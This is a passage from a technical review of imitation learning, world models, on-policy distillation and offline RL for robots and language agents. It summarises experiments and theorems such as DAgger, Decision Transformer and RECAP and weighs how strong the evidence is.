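The researchers tested the translator by replacing it with a network that guesses movements directly from pairs of images, while keeping the video model fixed. In simulation, success fell from 94% to zero for a robot arm and from 70% to zero for a robot hand turning a cube. It fell from 92.5% to 74.4% for a simpler pushing task. Learning the effects of movements may explain the difference, but so may the equation built into the original translator, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

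They then compared three systems on a real robot arm, all trained on DROID, a public collection of teleoperated recordings. On simple commands, such as pushing or picking up a named object, the world-action model DreamZero succeeded 90% of the time, VERA 60% and $\pi_{0.5}$, which doesn't predict video, 30%. When VERA failed, its generated clip usually showed the task done correctly, and the error came in turning the clip into movement. VERA did best of the three on harder commands that identified an object indirectly, such as the button that matches the colour of a wrench. The researchers suggest that training a video model to produce actions weakens some of the reasoning it had already learned.

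These results are encouraging for video models, but they don't isolate the effect of predicting video. DreamZero and VERA began as video generators, while $\pi_{0.5}$ began as a model of images and text, but the systems also differ in design.

Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WLA³*, come closer to isolating the benefit, because they added predictive parts to a single policy one at a time. Their system doesn't generate video. A separate network compresses the change between two moments into a short code, called a latent action, which the policy then learns to predict. That network learned the code from a collection of 84,100 hours of human video, robot recordings, handheld-device recordings and simulation. The researchers tested the policies on six tabletop tasks with changes to the lighting, the tablecloth and the positions of objects:

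| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 72.1% |
| With input from a world model trained beforehand | 76.3% |
| Also predicting the latent action for each movement | 79.8% |
| Also predicting a summary of the changes over 30 steps | 81.9% |

The averages come without trial counts, so it is hard to judge whether gains of two to four points exceed chance. The additions also brought in more data. The world model had trained on several collections that the cloned policy didn't use in the corresponding stage, and the network that supplied the latent actions had trained on all 84,100 hours. Some or all of the gain could come from those extra recordings rather than from predicting consequences.

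In the same system, the amount of data had a larger effect than the predictive parts. When Liu and colleagues increased the recordings in the policy's main training stage from 5,000 to 20,000 hours and changed nothing else, the success rate rose from 57.6% to 81.9%. This 24-point gain is well over twice what all the predictive parts added together.

A smaller experiment shows why predicting changes may still be valuable for robots. The policy placed an eraser on a shelf successfully 75% of the time when trained on all the robot demonstrations, but only 40% of the time when trained on a twentieth of them. Adding videos of people doing the task to the smaller set raised the success rate to 60%. The videos contained no robot movements to copy, so the policy learned from them only by predicting latent actions. Developers can therefore use a much larger supply of recordings, though the policy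 still needed robot data to turn what it learned into movement.

Dyna Robotics (2026) makes the largest claim of this kind, in a press release. The company says it pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video recorded by people, with no robot data. The model predicts the next frame and the next action, and needs a few hours of fine-tuning for a particular robot. According to the company, DYNA-2 completed 1.55 times as many tasks as its predecessor, DYNA-1, with the same data and number of training steps. At one customer's site, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed, compared with 46% for DYNA-1.

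The press release gives no trial counts, and the comparison is confounded even with matched data. DYNA-2 is built on a video generator and DYNA-1 on a model of images and language, so DYNA-2's advantage may come from the generator's earlier training. To isolate the benefit of prediction, the company would have to train one network twice, from the same starting weights and on the same recordings, and include the loss on future images in only one run. A third run, with future images taken from unrelated recordings, would show whether it mattered that the images showed the real consequences of the robot's actions. Researchers have run such comparisons on terminal agents, but none of these robot projects reports one.

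Comparisons with $\pi_{0.5}$ can't fill the gap, because its score evidently depends a great deal on the tasks and on how a competitor fine-tunes it. It scored 30% on simple commands in the VERA tests, 40% in Xiaomi's test on new tasks and 66% in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Demonstrators differ in skill, and a policy that copies all of them learns their slow and clumsy work too. Allshire and colleagues got better results by labelling recordings by operator than by keeping only the best ones. They trained a T-shirt-folding policy on everyone's recordings, with the operator's identity in some of the instructions. The policy finished in 8 of 10 trials when asked to fold like an especially quick and careful operator, and in 5 of 10 when asked to fold like a slower one. A policy trained only on the quick operator's recordings finished in 2 of 10,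 probably because it had much less data.

Physical Intelligence uses a similar idea for RL. Its $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (2025) learns from demonstrations, from the robot's own attempts and from corrections by people who step in during those attempts. The label describes how well an action turned out instead of who performed it. The method, called RECAP, has three main steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the outcome of each attempt provides a reward.
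2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to estimate from any point in an attempt how well the rest will go.
3. The trainer labels each action as good or bad by comparing the result with that estimate, and the policy learns to predict the action from the situation and the label.

Over a stretch of $N$ steps, the comparison is

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(h_{t+N}) - V(h_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $V$ is the estimate. The label is "good" if $A_t$ exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, suppose each second costs one point and the value function expects a robot to need another 60 seconds to fold a box. If it works for two seconds and the estimate falls to 50, it has gained eight seconds on expectations, so the trainer labels the movement as good. If it crushes a flap and the estimate rises to 65, the movement counts as bad. When the robot is put to work,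 its policy always receives the label "good".

RECAP's final step is a form of behaviour cloning, much as Eric Jang proposed. But RECAP is still RL, because rewards determine the labels and much of the data comes from the robot's own attempts. Unlike GRPO, it can mark one movement as a mistake in an attempt that eventually succeeds.

Physical Intelligence reports that on some of its hardest tasks this more than doubled throughput, the number of completed tasks per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of the increase in throughput must have come from working faster, because a robot whose failure rate falls from 20% to 10% completes only an eighth more tasks at the same speed. A robot that copies people also copies the slow pace of teleoperation, whereas a reward that takes time into account favours any faster method that still works. Reward doesn't explain all of the gain, though,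 since the human corrections are additional demonstrations.

Even so, the gains from RL here are important, because halving failures and doubling output can determine whether a robot is worth using. But RL started from a policy that could already roughly do the task.

Physical Intelligence presents $\pi_{0.7}$, introduced in April 2026, as a single general model that matches specialist policies tuned by RL. Liu and colleagues describe its training as relying on varied context, which means that the model receives more information than a command alone. The result would count against RL only if the model reached this level without training on rollouts by the specialists. If its training data include those rollouts, then it learned by imitation what the specialists discovered through reward. That would be distillation, which still depends on the earlier RL training.

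The Decoder notes that the company behind $\pi_{0.7}$ drew criticism for claiming that the model could generalise when it may have been recalling similar examples from its training. As training data grows, it becomes harder to tell whether a task is really new to a policy.

### Why walking is different

Robots learn to walk in nearly the opposite way. Developers usually train walking policies by RL in simulation, often with no demonstrations, and then transfer them to a real robot. The simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, and a simulated fall does no damage. Developers can vary the friction of the ground and the weight of the robot to prepare the policy for differences between the simulation and the real world.

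The reward for walking is also easy to define and available at every moment, because the simulator can continuously measure whether the robot is upright, how fast it is moving and how much energy it is using. Demonstrations are harder to obtain, since a person can't easily control a dozen leg joints in real time. The usual argument for prediction assumes that recordings are plentiful and rewards are rare, but the opposite is true for walking.

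Manipulation is less suited to this approach. Cloth, paper and cardboard are difficult to simulate accurately, and a reward for folding a shirt doesn't help a robot learn to load a dishwasher. But simulation may be improving. Allshire and colleagues built simulated versions of their three test tasks and compared 12 versions of their policies in simulation and on real arms, with 50 trials per task. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.85, so the simulated results usually showed which policies were better. RL requires greater accuracy, because a policy can learn to exploit simulator errors that would hardly affect a ranking of cloned policies.

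Robot walking is a clear counterexample to the idea that every capable agent gets most of its ability from prediction. It is weaker evidence about general agents, because a walking policy usually has one narrow skill and can't interpret instructions or recognize objects.

### Cloning can leave RL too little to work with

Cloning before RL can remove actions that RL could have reinforced, so the policy with the lowest prediction error isn't necessarily the best starting point. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (December 2025), Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that a policy trained to match recorded actions may fail to cover all the actions the demonstrator might have taken.

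The problem comes from having few recordings of each situation. Suppose a demonstrator picks up a mug by the rim one time in five and by the handle otherwise. If the data contain five recordings, there is a 33% chance that all five show the handle. A policy that matches them exactly will never try the rim, even if the rim is better for the next part of the task. A network also learns from similar situations, so its probability of choosing the rim may not fall to zero. But if it falls to one in ten thousand, a real robot is unlikely ever to try the rim.

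Wagenmaker and colleagues propose training the policy to allow for uncertainty about the demonstrator. The policy follows the recordings closely where there are many similar ones, and keeps a wider range of plausible actions where there are few. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would spoil precise movements that the policy already makes correctly. The researchers report that RL improved these policies more effectively than ordinary cloned ones, on both simulated and real robots.

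Generalist AI noticed a related trade-off when it compared eight pretraining datasets. It measured prediction error and *reverse KL divergence*, which is high when a policy makes movements that are unlikely given the recorded action. Models that scored low on both tended to do better with further supervised training. Models with high prediction error but low reverse KL tended to preserve several distinct ways of acting, which the company says can help later RL. The differences were small, about 5% in prediction error and 10% in reverse KL between the extremes on dexterity tasks. The company reports no RL experiment that tests the idea.

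The terminal experiments with ActObs give this idea some support, since the policy with more varied commands solved a wider range of tasks after RL. Variety matters even more for robots, because each attempt takes real time and a developer can't practically run thousands of them in the hope of recovering an action that cloning removed.

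## Why do copied policies drift off course, and does the cure need a reward?

As Betker noted, recordings of competent people contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. A cloned policy that makes one is then in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another and move even further from its training data. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

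### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy has a probability $\epsilon$ of choosing the wrong action in any situation the demonstrator reached. Suppose also that it never recovers from a mistake, so every later step is wasted too. Step $t$ then goes to waste if the policy made a mistake at that step or earlier, which has probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives the expected number of lost steps:

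$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big] \;\approx\; \epsilon\,(1+2+\dots+T) \;\approx\; \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds while $\epsilon T$ is small. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a policy that never recovers from a mistake loses about 5 steps on average, even though it is 99.9% accurate. If it instead gets back on course after one step and is as accurate as before, it loses only one step per mistake, or $\epsilon T = 0.1$ steps on average. In a 1,000-step task, the average loss is about 370 steps without recovery and one step with it.

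Ross and Bagnell's theorem shows that the extra cost of copying is at most $\epsilon T^2$ on any task where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost does grow this fast on some tasks, so a better guarantee needs either further assumptions or different data.

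### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Their own proposal, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes the data:

1. Train a policy by cloning the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

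The policy still learns by predicting the expert's actions, and no step uses a reward. Unlike in ordinary cloning, the policy's own actions determine which situations it trains on.

The guarantee depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that *it* reaches then has an extra cost of at most $u\epsilon T$. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. But if one mistake ruins the task, as when a robot drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

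Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps by a human driver, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each using one lap of data.

In the second test of DAgger, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck right up against one, a position the program never got into. DAgger collected these positions and the actions the program would take in them, and the policy trained on this data learned to get free.

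### When longer tasks do and don't make cloning worse

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether cloning is really as bad as the $\epsilon T^2$ result suggests. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it suffers no penalty for longer tasks. If $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^\star$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the cloned policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

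$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the highest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, a simple stand-in for the complexity of a network. The formula does not include the length of the task. For a task with one pass-or-fail mark, $R$ is 1 however many steps it takes.

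This is compatible with the older theorem, which treats $\epsilon$ as fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, and a policy that uses the same weights at every step can learn from all of them. Foster and colleagues show that with the ordinary cloning loss, more demonstrations reduce the chance that the policy departs from the expert *anywhere* in a rollout. In the worked example, demonstrations of 1,000 steps instead of 100 might therefore reduce $\epsilon$ to 0.0001. The policy would then lose about 48 of 1,000 steps, still roughly 5% of the task.

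The strongest assumption is that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. If it can't, some error remains however many demonstrations there are, and in general the harm from that error still grows with the length of the task. This probably happened with policies that copied the NetHack bot AutoAscend, since the bot used information they did not receive. The formula also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert varies, as people do, halving the shortfall can require four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

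Under these assumptions, DAgger has no general advantage over cloning, though it can help on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can learn the correction instead.

They also tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks of the same design, so an exact copy was possible. Longer tasks did not significantly increase the shortfall in the Atari game Beamrider or in Walker2d, a simulated walking task. The shortfall did grow with length in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also needed a more complex expert.

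Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or the force on a joint, can take any value in a range, which creates a further problem. A language agent can choose exactly the same token as its demonstrator, but a robot policy will almost never choose exactly the same angle. Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on how often the policy departs from the expert, so it gives no useful limit when the expert is deterministic and the actions are continuous. Because the policy departs slightly at almost every step, its performance depends on whether those small departures grow.

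Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copied policy's errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where the effect of a small push quickly dies away. They constructed a family of control problems in which the error during execution grows at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Growth at that rate multiplies the error by about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

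The proof relies on the learner not knowing exactly how the system responds to its actions. The policy might have to control either of two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't reveal which one, and the corrections that steady one system make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would fail to copy either expert.

This result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds the same randomness in every state. That includes offline RL, which uses recorded rewards as well as recorded actions, so adding a reward to the same recordings does not solve the problem.

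Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies can avoid the trap they constructed. One remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions before taking a new observation, as many large robot policies already do. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case without further access to the environment or the expert.

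| Work | Main assumptions | Effect of a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate in the expert's situations | Extra cost of up to $\epsilon T^2$ |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Expert labels the learner's situations and can correct any mistake at a cost of at most $u$ | Extra cost of up to $u\epsilon T$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Exact copying is possible; the same weights serve every step; total reward has a fixed limit | None |
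| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; unknown system; simple, smooth policy | Growth of at least $1.05^T$ in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet cloning did not get worse there as the task got longer. Exponential growth is therefore a risk in continuous control but not a general rule. The results of Foster and colleagues are more relevant to agents that produce text. The main uncertainty in those results is whether the network can reproduce the demonstrator, who may be a person with knowledge the agent lacks.

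### Misleading patterns in the recordings

Cloning can also fail because the demonstrations contain a pattern that stops holding once the policy is in control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict most of the braking from the light alone. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that waits for the light won't stop for a pedestrian. The same network would drive better if it were trained with the dashboard covered.

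More driving data of the same kind may not correct this, because the light and the braking coincide in nearly every frame. The informative frames, in which the driver is just starting to brake and the light is still off, are too few to affect the average loss much. De Haan et al. suggest finding the true causes through targeted experiments, by acting in the environment or questioning the expert. They tested this only in simplified settings.

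The misleading clue is often the policy's own previous action, as in the Pixels2Play experiments. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes a remedy for this case that uses only recordings.

A related problem arises when the demonstrator knows something that the recordings leave out. Ortega and colleagues explain in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that an agent can then mistake its own actions for evidence about the task.

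Suppose an agent learns to repair a failing service by copying recordings of engineers. Half the failures come from the database and half from the network, and the engineers learn which it is from a phone call that isn't in the recordings. They restart the database in 90% of database failures and 10% of network failures, so in the recordings a restart is good evidence of a database fault. The agent hasn't heard the call and restarts the database as a guess. If it then chooses its next step by predicting what an engineer would type, it will act as though there were a 90% chance of a database fault, although its guess provided no information and the chance is still 50%.

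In symbols, if $z$ is the hidden cause and $a$ the action, the recordings support the first of these statements, but an agent that chose $a$ without knowing $z$ needs the second:

$$p(z \mid a) \propto p(z)\,\pi^\star(a \mid z) \qquad\qquad p(z \mid \text{do}(a)) = p(z)$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ means that the agent itself took action $a$. The mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose a restart fixes half of all database faults and no network faults, and the service is still down after a restart. The chance of a database fault is now 33%, but an agent that counts its own restart command as evidence of a database fault will put the chance at 82% and may well restart the database again.

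More recordings won't help, because the pattern in them is real and the agent will only learn it more precisely. The fault disappears if the agent can see everything the engineers knew. Otherwise, it has to learn that only the results of its actions are evidence of the cause. To teach this, an engineer who knows the true cause could write down what they would do at each point while the agent acts. Over many sessions, the agent would learn that its own guesses don't indicate the cause. Training on the results of its own commands, as ECHO does, could also help.

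### On-policy data without a reward

These remedies often use on-policy data, meaning situations that the policy reached by its own actions. Replacing cloning with RL changes both the data and the feedback, but other methods change only one of the two:

| Feedback | On recorded rollouts | On the policy's own rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| From a demonstrator or teacher | Behaviour cloning | DAgger, on-policy distillation |
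| From reward | Offline RL | GRPO |

*On-policy distillation* applies the idea behind DAgger to language models, with a stronger model as the expert. The model in training, called the student, writes a rollout, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, the score for each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

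The trainer runs ordinary RL code with this score in place of the advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 90%, the score is +0.6. The method can therefore look like RL with a dense reward, but the score measures only agreement with the teacher, not whether the answer is right.

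Scoring each token also helps locate mistakes, which GRPO can't do within a single rollout. One test question involved ice cubes in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

Thinking Machines cites a comparison from the Qwen team's technical report on its Qwen3 models. All three rows concern a small model, tested on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond):

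| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Cloning, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Cloning, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored seven points higher than RL on AIME 2024 with a tenth of the compute. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about two problems, but the difference in compute is too large to dismiss.

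Thinking Machines then ran its own version. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, which brought Qwen to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. By extrapolation, if cloning had kept improving the model at the same rate, reaching 70% would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation, depending on whether generating the teacher's answers is counted. The results suggest that having the teacher assess the student's own work takes much less computation than training the student on more of the teacher's answers.

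The method works poorly when the student almost never produces the kind of text its teacher rates highly, because the teacher then has little to reinforce. Developers therefore usually train the student to copy some of the teacher's answers first. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which summarises a paper on the method's failures, reports that token-by-token scoring can also be brittle in long tasks. This may be because DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes, and a teacher given a long, confused rollout may be unable to continue it well either.

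### Where the teacher's ability came from

In another experiment, which gives the clearest comparison with RL, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for the RL run. Together with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, this reduced the computation by a factor of 50 to 100.

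Although the student needed no reward for correct answers, its teacher did. The two models were identical before the RL run, so everything the student gained from the teacher had come from reward. The saving applies only to the second model, since the RL run had to come first. Thinking Machines concludes that RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which another model can then learn quickly. On-policy data and dense feedback can therefore cure drift without a reward if a good teacher exists, but this doesn't explain how the first good teacher came about.

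Developers now use this division of labour on purpose. *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026* (2026), a post by the AI company VESSL AI, reports that a growing share of leading open-model developers train separate specialists by RL and then combine them into one student by on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialised teachers.

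The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with ordinary chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the company score to 41%. Distillation restored behaviour that the model had first acquired partly through RL.

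Some teachers instead get their advantage from extra information. In *self-distillation*, the teacher can be the same model as the student, but it is given a correct worked solution along with the problem, while the student gets only the problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) tested whether the solution itself caused the improvement by giving the teacher the solution to a *different* problem and telling it that this was neither an answer nor a hint. Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters still improved on three sets of competition problems. At least some of the benefit must therefore come from how a worked example changes the teacher's behaviour, which means the model already had some of the ability but didn't use it by default.

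## Can an agent trained by prediction choose well and outdo its teachers?

Richens et al. proved that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model. But a world model only predicts outcomes, so it can't become an agent without something that ranks them.

Developers have three main ways to provide that ranking. They can label recorded behaviour with the score it earned and then request a high score, search for actions whose predicted result matches a goal, or run RL inside the world model. All three need a source of goals or rewards. With any of these methods, an agent that learned from people may also be limited by how well those people performed.

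### Requesting a high score

RL normally uses reward to decide which actions to make more likely. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) to make reward an input instead. The policy trains on recordings labelled with the total reward that followed each step, called the *return*:

$$L_{\text{return}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g_t)$$

This is behaviour cloning with one more input, $g_t$, the reward earned in the recording from step $t$ onwards. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the user gets good behaviour from the trained policy by setting that input to the maximum. The method therefore uses reward twice, once when developers label the recordings and again when the user picks a target.

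In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the kind of network that language models use. If the user requests a return of 90 and the agent earns 5, the requested return drops to 85 for the next input. In a small demonstration, they trained the network only on random walks through a graph, where each step lost one point until the walk reached its goal. When they requested the highest plausible return at each step, the network produced the shortest paths, although nobody had demonstrated them on purpose.

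They also tested the method on simulated walking robots, using recordings of partly trained and expert RL agents. The table shows their average results across three robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is an offline RL method, so it learns from recorded rewards without acting.

| Source of the recordings | Cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
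| One partly trained policy | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 |
| Everything an agent did while reaching that level | 22.9 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Half from a partly trained policy, half from an expert | 58.7 | 100.8 | 90.7 |

The return label made no difference when a single policy had produced all the recordings, but it helped a great deal when they mixed good and bad behaviour. The trained policy could then learn from all the recordings and imitate the good behaviour. Chen and colleagues checked this explanation by cloning only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the recordings. Cloning with the best of these percentages usually worked about as well as Decision Transformer, but finding that percentage required testing the cloned policies in the environment.

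The results on Atari games were less even. Trained on 1% of an RL agent's recorded play, Decision Transformer scored nearly twice as much as cloning in Breakout (267.5 against 138.9, on a scale where a professional player scores 100). In Qbert, it scored 15.4, far below CQL's 104.2.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games. It learned from 4.1 billion steps of play, recorded from RL agents at every stage of their training. The network scored 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the recorded play. It did better than the other multi-game methods they trained, but agents trained separately on single games were still the strongest. They trained each network only once because training took a long time.

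Nobody had to choose a target for each game, because the network also learned to predict the return. At each step it samples a target $R$ from a distribution tilted towards high values:

$$p(R) \propto p_\theta(R \mid h_t)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

With $\kappa = 10$, the paper's setting, the highest return on the scale gets about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest. The network therefore targets a very high return unless it assigns that return an extremely low probability.

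Several successors change the policy's input. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) calculate each game's target from the recorded rewards because they consider the original method too dependent on human expertise. *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews versions that use a short demonstration, a future state, or a task description learned by a world model.

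### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always returns 5 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble returns 3 on average, so the safe action is better. But every recording with a return of 10 shows someone gambling, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 will always gamble and will average 3.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula behind this. If $\beta$ is the policy that produced the recordings, a network trained on unlimited data will learn

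$$\pi(a \mid h, g) = \beta(a \mid h)\,\frac{P(g \mid h, a)}{P(g \mid h)}$$

The safe action never returns 10, so a policy asked for a return of 10 never takes it. More data only makes the network learn this more precisely. Requesting a return of 5 would solve the problem here, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best achievable average.

The tilted sampling in the multi-game network would not help either. If the recordings contain equal numbers of safe actions and gambles, and returns run from 0 to 10, the network would choose 10 as its target about 98% of the time. Eric Jang's proposal to label behaviour with its eventual score and then request the best score has the same weakness.

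Sometimes no target return makes the policy choose well. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the only possible returns are 0 (failure) and 1 (success). Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the recordings, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Half of the successful recordings then show the bad action. A policy conditioned on success will therefore choose each action half the time and succeed in 50% of attempts, when always choosing the good action would succeed in 90%.

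That is still much better than the recordings, which succeed 18% of the time. If the policy could act and learn from its own new recordings, a second round would raise the share of good actions from 50% to 90%, and a third would raise it to nearly 99%. When each attempt is marked pass or fail, repeatedly cloning one's own successes is a simple form of RL. The shortfall in this example therefore comes from cloning successes only once, and from someone else's actions.

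Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the return it was given as a target:

$$\text{target} - J(\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action does not have its usual result, $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that achieved the target, and $H$ is the number of steps. If nothing after the start is random and the recordings include the best possible return, the policy can be optimal. Even a little randomness can substantially reduce the policy's return when the task is long or few recordings achieved the target.

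Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that Atari games and simulated walking involve almost no chance, so the problem had not shown up in the usual tests. They built three tasks that do involve chance. In the simplest, one action always gave a reward of 1 and two gambles had negative rewards on average. Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best setting, while CQL got the full 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, Decision Transformer reached the winning tile in 57% of games, and increasing its data from 250,000 to 5 million frames did not help.

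Their remedy, called ESPER, labels each recording with the average return of similar behaviour instead of its own return. One network sorts the recordings into groups, and a second predicts what the environment will do next. The first network learns to form groups that reveal what the agent did but don't help the second predict chance events. In the luck example, every gamble would get the label 3 and every safe action the label 5, so requesting the highest label would produce the safe action. ESPER won 81% of its games of 2048, compared with 70% for CQL. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and training the two networks against each other can be unstable.

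The robot method RECAP, which labels actions as good or bad by comparing them with an expected result, is partly protected from the effects of luck. If half the recordings are gambles, the expected payment is 4, so every safe action is labeled "good" but only 30% of the gambles are. A policy given the label "good" would gamble 23% of the time and average about 4.5. That is much better than 3, but luck still affects the labels.

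### When offline RL does better than cloning

Offline RL avoids the luck problem by estimating what each action is worth on average. Methods such as CQL learn a function $Q$ that satisfies

$$Q(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \max_{a'} Q(h_{t+1}, a')\big]$$

In the example, the gamble is worth 3 on average and the safe action is worth 5, so the agent chooses the safe action.

Because $Q$ rates each step separately, offline RL can also combine parts of different recordings, which researchers call *trajectory stitching*. Suppose one robot went from A to B and then into a ditch, while another went from C to B and on to the goal. Offline RL can learn that B is good because the goal is reachable from it, and that going from A to B is therefore worthwhile. A return-conditioned policy has no recording to imitate that starts at A and ends well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that such policies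 can't stitch recordings together in general, even with unlimited data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this their central limitation.

In long tasks, a return-conditioned policy can need far more data than offline RL. It may need many recordings that are correct at every step, and hardly any recordings may meet that standard, while offline RL needs only enough examples of each step.

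Offline RL has its own weakness, because the maximum in the formula favours actions whose value the network has overestimated, and the agent can't try those actions to discover the error. CQL compensates by keeping its estimates low.

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in theory and in experiments with mazes, Atari games and robot manipulation. Offline RL did significantly better when rewards were sparse or the recordings were noisy. They identified conditions under which it can beat cloning even when all the recordings come from an expert. They also showed that offline RL trained on sufficiently noisy, poor recordings can beat cloning trained on expert ones, especially in long tasks. Noisy recordings include what happens after a mistake, which expert recordings rarely do, and offline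 RL can use the rewards to learn which actions to avoid.

The advantage did not carry over to playing many games at once. Lee and colleagues struggled to get good results from CQL on their 41 Atari games, where return conditioning did best. They used different kinds of network for the two methods, so the comparison doesn't show which learning rule is better. It still helps explain why return conditioning remained attractive despite its theoretical faults, since it is as simple to train as a language model.

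### Searching for actions that reach a goal

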